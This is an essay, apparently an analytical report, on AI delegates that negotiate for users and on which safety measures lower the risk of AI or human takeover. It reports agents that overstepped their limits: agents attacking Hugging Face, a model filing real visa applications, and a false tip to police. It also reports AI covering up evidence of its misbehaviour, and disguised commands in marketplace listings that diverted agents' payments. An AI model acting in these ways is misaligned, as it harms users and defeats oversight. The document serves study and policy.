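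Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are more worried about what happens when powerful institutions stop needing people. They call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the curse of oil wealth. They think better laws and institutions would not be enough, because the incentive to neglect people would keep weakening those protections. They propose first building AI that makes workers more productive, so that people stay economically relevant for longer, and later aligning AI directly with individual users and giving everyone some control in the AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe how competition could displace people, also suggest AI delegates as a partial remedy.

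For a delegate to preserve its user's power, four things have to be true:

- The delegate serves its user, even when others try to mislead it.
- It is about as capable as the agents it deals with.
- Its supplier cannot redirect it.
- Its user has something that others need or are forced to respect.

### How well agents serve the people they represent

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. A customer might want a restaurant that served a particular dish and had live music. The researchers measured what the customer gained from a purchase as

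V × F − P

where V is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, F is 1 if the purchase includes all of it and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price. If the full order is worth $40, a $20 meal that meets every requirement gains the customer $20. An $18 meal at a restaurant without music loses the customer $18.

When the agents saw only the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary search. As the list of results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell.

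Some of the simulated businesses tried to cheat by putting fake awards, scare stories about competitors or disguised commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and the disguised commands often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, homes and electronics. The buyers' agents had strict budgets, which a small Qwen model exceeded in about 12% of cases and GPT-4o mini in only 0.4%. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the list price. Agents also bargained less hard when their users could afford more.

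The buyers' agents failed their users by mistake. Neither experiment gave them a reason to favour anyone else, so the results cannot show whether a delegate with its own aims would stay loyal.

### What a weaker agent costs, and whether anyone notices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them in an online marketplace without asking for approval. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned.

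The company ran the market four times, but people exchanged goods based on only one of the runs. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average and got better prices. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

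| Experiment | Cost of a weaker agent when selling | Cost of a weaker agent when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, simulated sales | 7% to 14% less income | 1% to 2% higher payments |
| Anthropic, real belongings | $2.68 less per item | $2.45 more per item |

The average price in Anthropic's market was about $20, so using a weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of an item's price. A 2% overpayment is a smaller share, but it comes to $8,000 on a $400,000 house.

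In this experiment, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, so people could not make up for a weak agent by giving it better instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that results depended much more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. If that is true of real shops, a customer who pays for a better agent may gain less than a shop that upgrades its own.

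People with weaker agents got worse deals but did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four runs, without revealing which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

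The experiment was too small to prove that people can't tell the difference. Even if 65% of people really preferred the stronger agent's results, a test with 28 participants would detect it only about 31% of the time. But these participants could compare four sets of deals side by side, while a real customer would see one price and have no way of knowing what a better agent would have paid.

The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents probably make fewer mistakes. The gap between strong and weak agents may still remain, because companies will be able to use the newer models too.

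Krier would provide a basic agent for people who cannot afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. He also suggests vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power, and expects the cost to fall. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But one side's better agent can make a negotiation go worse for the other side, while a better phone does not make a call worse for the other person. In a dispute over a large contract, a company could also pay for far more computing power than a public voucher would cover.

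A deal between unequal agents could still leave both sides better off. If the drummer's agent bargains much better, it might charge the neighbour $78 instead of $65. The neighbour would still get a night's sleep and come out $2 ahead. Over thousands of deals, though, most of the gains would go to whoever had the best agents, and that wealth would bring political influence.

### Who else controls the agent

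A company that supplies millions of delegates could influence what their users buy, read and vote for. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that much depends on whether agents work within one company's platform or across several. For instance, a shopping agent that belongs to an online store has little reason to send customers to a cheaper one. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its personal AI would have a similar conflict of interest.

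Under Krier's proposal, an agent would put the law first, then its supplier's terms of service, and then its user's wishes. A supplier could refuse requests that it thought would harm its brand. That could leave people without help when they most need it, for example if they wanted their delegate to organise a boycott of its supplier.

His answer is competition, since users could take their business elsewhere, and he expects them to identify and abandon bad agents quickly. Project Deal is evidence against users identifying bad agents, because people did not notice when their agents did worse. Independent testers could do better by giving several suppliers' agents the same task and publishing the results. But they would find it harder to catch an agent that served its user well on ordinary purchases and acted against that user only in an election.

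Users may also find it hard to leave a supplier, because a delegate that has learned their habits over ten years is more useful than a new one, unless they can take that knowledge with them. Krier therefore wants users to fully control the profile an agent builds of them.

People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't depend on a supplier. But models small enough to run on a home computer are weaker, and they include both of the small open-weight models that the cheats fooled in Bansal and colleagues' market. For now, people who want an agent that no company can redirect may have to accept one that strangers can deceive more easily.

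### The same fault in millions of delegates

Delegates would have access to people's money, private information and legal authority. If they were misaligned, a joint takeover would be easier because they would already be acting in millions of people's names. They would also have good reasons to communicate with one another often, so collusion among them would be harder to detect than secret messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

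Shared faults could do harm even if nobody intended it. Suppose delegates vote on their users' behalf on a proposal that 52% of people support. If they misjudge 5% of supporters and 5% of opponents, the proposal still passes with about 51.8% of the vote (0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.05). If they misjudge 5% of supporters but no opponents, the vote in favour falls to 49.4% and the proposal fails. Each user's delegate would still be right at least 95% of the time, so most people would have no reason to complain.

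Krier thinks millions of separate relationships between users and agents are safer than one central AI whose failure would be catastrophic. He believes people can find and correct faults as they go. Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* introduces him as thinking that AI alignment has gone better than expected. But he acknowledges that many agents may be built on the same few models. Customising them for different users would give them different preferences and styles but might not fix a fault in the original model.

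In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Jurcys and Fenwick expect markets of AI agents to suffer from conflict, collusion and poor coordination. They propose that institutions supervise the agents, using technical rules to prevent these failures and legal remedies when they occur. Krier also keeps a large role for the state, with courts enforcing the agents' agreements and governments banning actions too dangerous to bargain over, such as making a pandemic pathogen.

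### When the user has nothing to bargain with

The most serious objection applies even to a perfectly loyal and brilliant delegate. Let J be what a company can earn with a worker's help, and F what it can earn without it. The most that the worker's delegate can win is

J − F

If a firm can make 100 with a worker and 40 without, there is 60 to bargain over, and even a mediocre AI agent might get the worker half of that, or 30. If AI raises what the firm can make without the worker to 98, even the best agent can win at most 2, because the firm barely needs the worker.

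Property and legal rights can give people leverage even when nobody needs their labor, because others must then get their consent. Copyright shows how much this leverage depends on the law. Jurcys and Fenwick report about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp that was reportedly worth over $250 million. Negotiating with each author would cost too much, so Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents do it. But in March 2026 the Trump administration took the position that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, which requires no permission, though it left the question to the courts. If the courts agree, an author's agent will have little to sell except work that AI companies cannot already get.

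How much an agent can get for its user depends on the user's money as well as their rights. If the drummer has the right to play and her neighbour can spare only $30, no agent can buy the neighbour a quiet night, however badly he needs one. If he has a right to quiet instead, he can sleep, or sell the right if someone offers enough. Krier recognises this problem, noting that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute his land at a low price because he needs cash at once. Krier treats who starts with which rights as a constitutional choice, to be settled by existing law and democratic politics.

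That makes delegates dependent on governments that still answer to voters. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that no court can force a ruler to keep a promise once the ruler controls the courts. Krier hopes that public records of the agents' deals, together with automated audits, would make it politically damaging to seize people's property. They would make seizures easier to see, but a government with automated police and no need for taxpayers might seize property anyway.

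Delegates can also take over some of the leverage they are meant to protect, such as people's power to boycott a company. If delegates make nearly all purchases, companies have more reason to appeal to the delegates than to the people they represent.

Defenders can reply that delegates were always meant to work alongside other measures. Drago and Laine combine them with efforts to keep people economically useful and to make institutions more democratic. Krier's basic allowance of computing power would give people both an agent and something of value for it to bargain with. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose giving people keys to computing power.

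Delegates might be most useful before AI replaces most workers. Until then, employers need staff and governments need taxpayers, so a coalition of millions could demand shares in AI companies or stronger legal rights. Agents could make such a coalition far easier to organise. The opportunity may be brief, because agents capable of negotiating for millions of workers could probably also do many of their jobs.

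## Which safety priorities help whether one AI or many would take control

Many safety measures guard against one way of losing control but do little about the others. For example, a personal AI delegate might help its user bargain with an employer, but it would not stop a misaligned system from taking over its developer's data centres. Researchers disagree about which way of losing control is most likely, so measures that help against several are especially valuable.

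A robust priority is a safety measure that lowers the risk of disempowerment on at least one main route and raises it on none. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one route to catastrophe does not prove that total risk has fallen, because other routes may remain open and several safeguards may share a weakness.

The table applies this test to ten measures. Its entries are judgements about the direction of each effect, not measurements. "Unclear" means a measure could either raise or lower the risk, or has no obvious effect.

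| Measure | One-system takeover | Joint takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Human power grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lowers | Lowers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside evaluation and incident investigation | Lowers | Lowers | Unclear | Lowers |
| Security of model weights | Lowers | Lowers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Defence of infrastructure and public health | Lowers | Lowers | Unclear | Lowers |
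| Verifiable limits on computing power and pace | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Unclear |
| Diversity in training and suppliers | Unclear | Lowers | Unclear | Lowers |
| Limits on AI in command of armies and states | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |
| Guarantees of income, ownership and political rights | Unclear | Unclear | Lowers | Lowers |
| Open release | Lowers | Raises | Unclear | Unclear |
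| Centralisation | Unclear | Lowers | Unclear | Raises |

Only limits on AI in command lower the risk on all four routes. Seven other measures are not rated as raising the risk on any route, but each has an unclear effect on at least one, so they are only provisionally robust. Open release and centralisation are not robust, though either could still be worthwhile for someone confident about which danger is greatest.

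### How second best on every route can win

Suppose the total risk of disempowerment is 20%, with five percentage points on each route. Each route has a specialised measure that cuts its risk by 60% and does nothing about the others. There is also a general measure that cuts the risk on every route by 25%, so it is second best on all four. If people can afford only one measure:

- a specialised measure removes 0.6 × 5 = 3 points of risk
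- the general measure removes 0.25 × 20 = 5 points

Suppose people are confident that one-system takeover accounts for 70% of the risk, or 14 points. The measure specialised for that route removes 8.4 points, while the general one still removes five. The specialised measure removes more risk whenever its route accounts for more than about 42% of the total (0.25 / 0.6). But if the forecast is wrong and one-system takeover accounts for only 10% of the risk, the specialised measure removes 1.2 points.

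Side effects make a specialised measure harder to justify. If it also raises the risk on one other route by 30%, and the remaining risk is spread evenly over the three routes it doesn't target, it beats the general measure only if the route it targets accounts for at least half of the total risk.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether experts are that confident about one route. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks over the next five years.

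The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, first if governments and companies added no new AI safeguards, and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are five of the results:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
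| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment could lead to a takeover by one AI or many. Centralised power is closest to a human power grab, and competition contributes to both gradual disempowerment and careless development. The experts' average estimates for the three were within about two points of each other, which gives little reason to plan for only one.

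However, these figures cannot simply replace the invented ones in the calculation. The risks overlap, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, both far less than permanent disempowerment. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people judged some risks. Specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other informed people. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although with a stricter definition of catastrophe.

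The experts judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together. A developer that takes precautions bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit, so it has a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

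The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and data, although any limit on computing power would need those companies' help. The experts were not asked which safeguards work, so their answers can be used to identify dangers but not to rank the measures in the first table.

### Outside evaluation and incident investigation

Evaluators from outside a lab can look for hidden aims before a system is powerful enough to act on them. They can also investigate minor incidents to learn whether agents coordinate. If they have access to training data, they may find a secret loyalty that a coup plotter has planted. Their effect on gradual disempowerment is unclear, because people can lose influence without any AI misbehaving, and a favorable evaluation of a system may encourage institutions to give it more work.

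Catching an AI doing something harmful isn't enough to show that it is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. For instance, a model might delete a file because it misunderstood an instruction. Without an investigation, people could panic over a misunderstanding or dismiss a real warning.

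METR proposed a procedure in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask:

- which models were involved and which safeguards were active
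- whether the agents deceived people or colluded
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour
- whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation might take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

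There are many incidents to investigate. By May, METR had documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible.

The outside investigation of that attack fell short of METR's proposal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part, says OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they neither saw the company's own report before publication nor checked its claims. Redwood considers OpenAI's openness an excellent precedent. Still, a company can limit any investigation that depends on its cooperation.

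American agencies have begun to define what companies should report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary federal guidance from October on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The guidance also covers near-misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the company. In one recent case, an Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

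Members of Congress have proposed several stronger measures:

- Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent board of five members. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that it could demand evidence by subpoena and would have to publish its findings.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act would put a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would have no enforcement powers and would not assign legal liability.
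- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers of the most capable models tell the government about dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to resist shutdown among the incidents they would have to report.

A seven-day deadline helps only if companies notice incidents quickly. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September. Under the proposed law, the seven days would have begun in September.

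Hoefer also points out that a frank report helps other companies avoid the same failure but gives prosecutors and people suing the company evidence of what its engineers knew and when. Companies might therefore report as little as they can. A board that does not assign blame could encourage them to say more, though it could not stop a court from using what they said.

Security is probably a more serious obstacle than money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which is very little compared with what the leading labs spend. But every outsider with deep access gives thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

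The best objection is that investigators learn from failures that leave evidence. A capable misaligned AI might cause no incidents until it was ready to seize power, or might erase the records of those it did cause. METR itself warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Investigation is therefore most useful before AI systems become good at avoiding detection.

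### Defence of infrastructure and public health

Making power grids harder to disable and people harder to infect helps protect against one misaligned AI, many AIs or a group of human plotters, so defenders do not need to know in advance which will attack. This is much of the appeal of Buterin's plan to speed up defensive technology. The effect on gradual disempowerment is unclear. Manual controls would keep people able to run essential services, but relying on AI guards would give AIs authority over those services.

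Governments took modest steps on computer security in 2026. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that in June CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws first. In September, NSA (2026) published advice on basic security against attackers who use AI. These steps don't require private hospitals to replace old software, and they don't protect people from pathogens.

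The people who pay for protection often receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose air filters for an office building cost $10,000 and prevent $50,000 in illness, but only $5,000 of that saving goes to the building's owner. The owner will not buy them without a subsidy or a legal requirement, even though their benefit to society is five times their cost.

The strongest objection to prioritising outer defences is that the most dangerous AI may not have to break in. A system that already runs a lab's research or an army's drones has legitimate access. Strong defences would protect other institutions from it, but they would not take away the power its owners had given it.

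### Keeping people in command

Governments can refuse to give AI authority over weapons, arrests and senior appointments. A single misaligned system would then have no army to turn against people. The joint takeover by military AIs that Cotra describes would also be much less likely, because the AIs would not have been given command. Human soldiers and officials could refuse to take part in a coup. A state that still needed these people would also have a reason to look after them, which would help guard against gradual disempowerment.

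First, governments need to know what AI they are using. Auditors found that 73 of 82 known uses of AI at the US Department of Agriculture had no authorisation to operate and did not appear in its cybersecurity tracking system, according to ExecutiveGov. The AI INSIGHT Act, a bill introduced in November, would help federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each agent's access and shut agents off if necessary. The bill covers only civilian systems, so it would not limit AI in military command.

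A rule that requires human approval can also become a formality. An officer who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each, and may end up agreeing to nearly everything. Human command is meaningful only if people have time to examine a decision, information from sources other than the AI, and no fear of punishment for saying no.

The main drawback of requiring human approval is that it slows decisions, and the best objection is that rivals may not accept the requirement. An army that waits for approval could lose to one that does not. An agreement between armies would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a person is making a decision or merely pressing a button.

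This objection is strongest for air defence, where seconds matter, and much weaker for domestic institutions. Having human judges and police officers doesn't give foreign armies an advantage. Governments could therefore reserve domestic policing, courts and appointments for people without waiting for a treaty. That would provide most of the protection against a coup, but less of the protection against military AIs that turned on people.

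### Limits on computing power and pace

A limit that everyone can verify would make it harder for one developer to race ahead in secret. It would also give researchers more time to align AI systems and leave fewer copies available for a joint takeover. If the limit applied to all companies and countries, it would slow the replacement of people without making any one company or country fall behind. However, whoever enforced the limit could exempt their own systems, so its effect on human power grabs depends on who enforces it and who oversees them.

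Leading developers have called for slower AI development, but the computing limits that governments had adopted by late 2026 mostly served to restrict China's access to chips rather than to slow development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how the United States tightened its restrictions on China that month. An interim rule addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia also announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips were.

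Restrictions on one country do not slow the leading developers elsewhere. They could even raise the risk of a one-system takeover by leaving the leader with weaker rivals. But a treaty that limited everyone would also need reliable ways to locate chips, so Nvidia's location checks could become useful for enforcing it.

Some proposals in Congress address dangerous progress more directly. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for various AI rules, with proposals including mandatory off switches and bans on superintelligence. Because one party controls Congress and the other controls the White House, it is uncertain which proposals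 will become law.

Slower progress would also delay benefits. If new AI-designed medicines would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to a million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered by more than 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that nobody would use the extra time well, could reasonably oppose the delay.

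The most serious technical objection to computing limits is that AI keeps needing less computing power to do the same things. Suppose a government inspects every site with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and the number needed for a dangerous system halves each year. After three years, the government would have to inspect every site with more than 12,500. Eventually there would be too many sites to watch without something like the surveillance that opponents of concentrated power fear. Computing limits are therefore better for gaining a few years than for protecting people permanently.

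### Alignment research

Learning to build AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend would remove the main cause of takeovers, whether by one system or by several acting together. The effects on the other two routes are less certain. Christiano expects aligned AI to warn its owners when competition is leading to a terrible outcome, but companies would also hand more work to AI they trusted. Obedient AI would help someone carry out a coup, unless it was also trained to refuse illegal orders.

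The results so far are mixed. The differences between models in AE Studio's experiment suggest that training can correct particular faults, but they don't suggest that a much more capable model would have no hidden aims. The Delphi panel thought pragmatic efforts would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment.

Alignment research takes computing power and skilled people that labs could use to make their products more capable. But customers want AI that follows instructions, so labs have a commercial reason to do some of this research. Critics of alignment research fear that it mostly helps labs sell AI sooner. Public money would therefore do more good in areas that companies neglect, such as preventing collusion among many agents or checking systems too capable for people to judge without help.

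Containing AI systems and monitoring what they do can limit the damage when training fails, whether one system is misaligned or many are.

### Security, diversity and economic rights

Securing model weights stops thieves from running a dangerous system without its developer's precautions. It can also stop an AI from copying itself out of the lab, so it helps against takeovers by one AI or many. It has no obvious effect on gradual disempowerment. Its effect on a human power grab depends on whom it restrains. Security that keeps out everyone except the chief executive gives that person exclusive access to the best AI, but requiring a separate team to approve any use of the weights or change to them makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in the AI.

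Securing a model's weights would not stop rivals from copying its abilities by training on its answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October proposal for federal guidance against this.

Diversity in training and suppliers makes a joint takeover less likely, because systems with different faults are less likely to fail or conspire together. It also makes it harder for a secret loyalty in one company's AI to spread through an entire army. Its effect on takeover by a single system is unclear, since independent development raises both the chance that at least one system is misaligned and the chance that another can stop it. Extra suppliers make customers less dependent on one company, but they also add to the competition that displaces people.

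Guarantees of income, ownership and political rights mainly protect against gradual disempowerment and human power grabs. They would probably do little against a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to honour them after seizing control. Income alone would leave people dependent on whoever controls the state, whereas shares in AI companies and enforceable political rights would give them some power to resist. Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to consider laws on workers' welfare, but such laws could raise incomes without giving people any more control.

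### Open release and centralisation

Open release makes a takeover by one AI harder because more people have capable systems to resist it with. It may make a joint takeover easier because nobody can recall a misaligned model, though Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence of this. The other two effects are unclear, since open models can help employers as well as small businesses, and rulers as well as citizens.

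Centralisation has nearly the opposite strengths. Having fewer developers makes a joint takeover less likely, because there are fewer potential conspirators and less pressure to race. But it also makes a human power grab easier, because fewer outsiders can resist it. The other two effects are unclear. A central project might take more care, but no rival would notice its mistakes, and it could replace people even without competitors.

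Other measures can make both open release and centralisation safer. Clean indoor air and well-protected computers make open release less dangerous for a country, while a centralised project is less dangerous if outsiders can investigate it and human soldiers can refuse its orders. This is a good reason to put these protections in place before deciding whether to release the most capable models or merge the leading labs.

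### The case against robust priorities

Trying to guard against everything can leave every effort too small to work. Suppose a government has a budget of 100 units, and each of four measures works only if it receives at least 40. If the government gives 25 to each, none will work, but if it gives 50 to each of two, both will. Data centre inspections are plausibly a measure of this kind, because a developer could move its secret project to a site that nobody inspected.

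This is a good argument against spreading money evenly, but not against choosing a few measures that help on several routes. There is also a political danger that governments will pick the cheapest item on a long list, such as advice about passwords, and claim to have made people safe.

A deeper objection is that many apparently separate measures depend on trustworthy AI. METR used one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to help investigate it, and defenders use AI to find flaws in their software. If alignment fails everywhere, these protections could fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people may need the same institutions to prevent a disaster and to recover from it.

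A measure can therefore look effective on average but fail when people need it most. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment fails everywhere. If it does, the chance of disempowerment is 50%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 5%. The total risk is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%

Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI is trustworthy and a 30% chance that alignment has failed, and that the risk is 5% in the first case and 50% in the second. A measure that cuts the risk by 40%, but only when AI is trustworthy, lowers the overall risk by 1.4 percentage points (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05). A measure that cuts it by 10%, but only when alignment has failed, lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5). This favours protections that still work without trustworthy AI, such as manual controls for power stations, air filters, human soldiers and physical limits on chips.

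There is also a case for alignment research. If it cut the chance of general failure from 30% to 25%, it would lower the risk by about 2.3 percentage points, more than either of the other measures. Someone who thinks that is achievable could put alignment first, even though its effects on gradual disempowerment and human power grabs are unclear. If researchers seem unlikely to solve the problem in time, more effort should go into limiting the pace of AI and keeping people in command.
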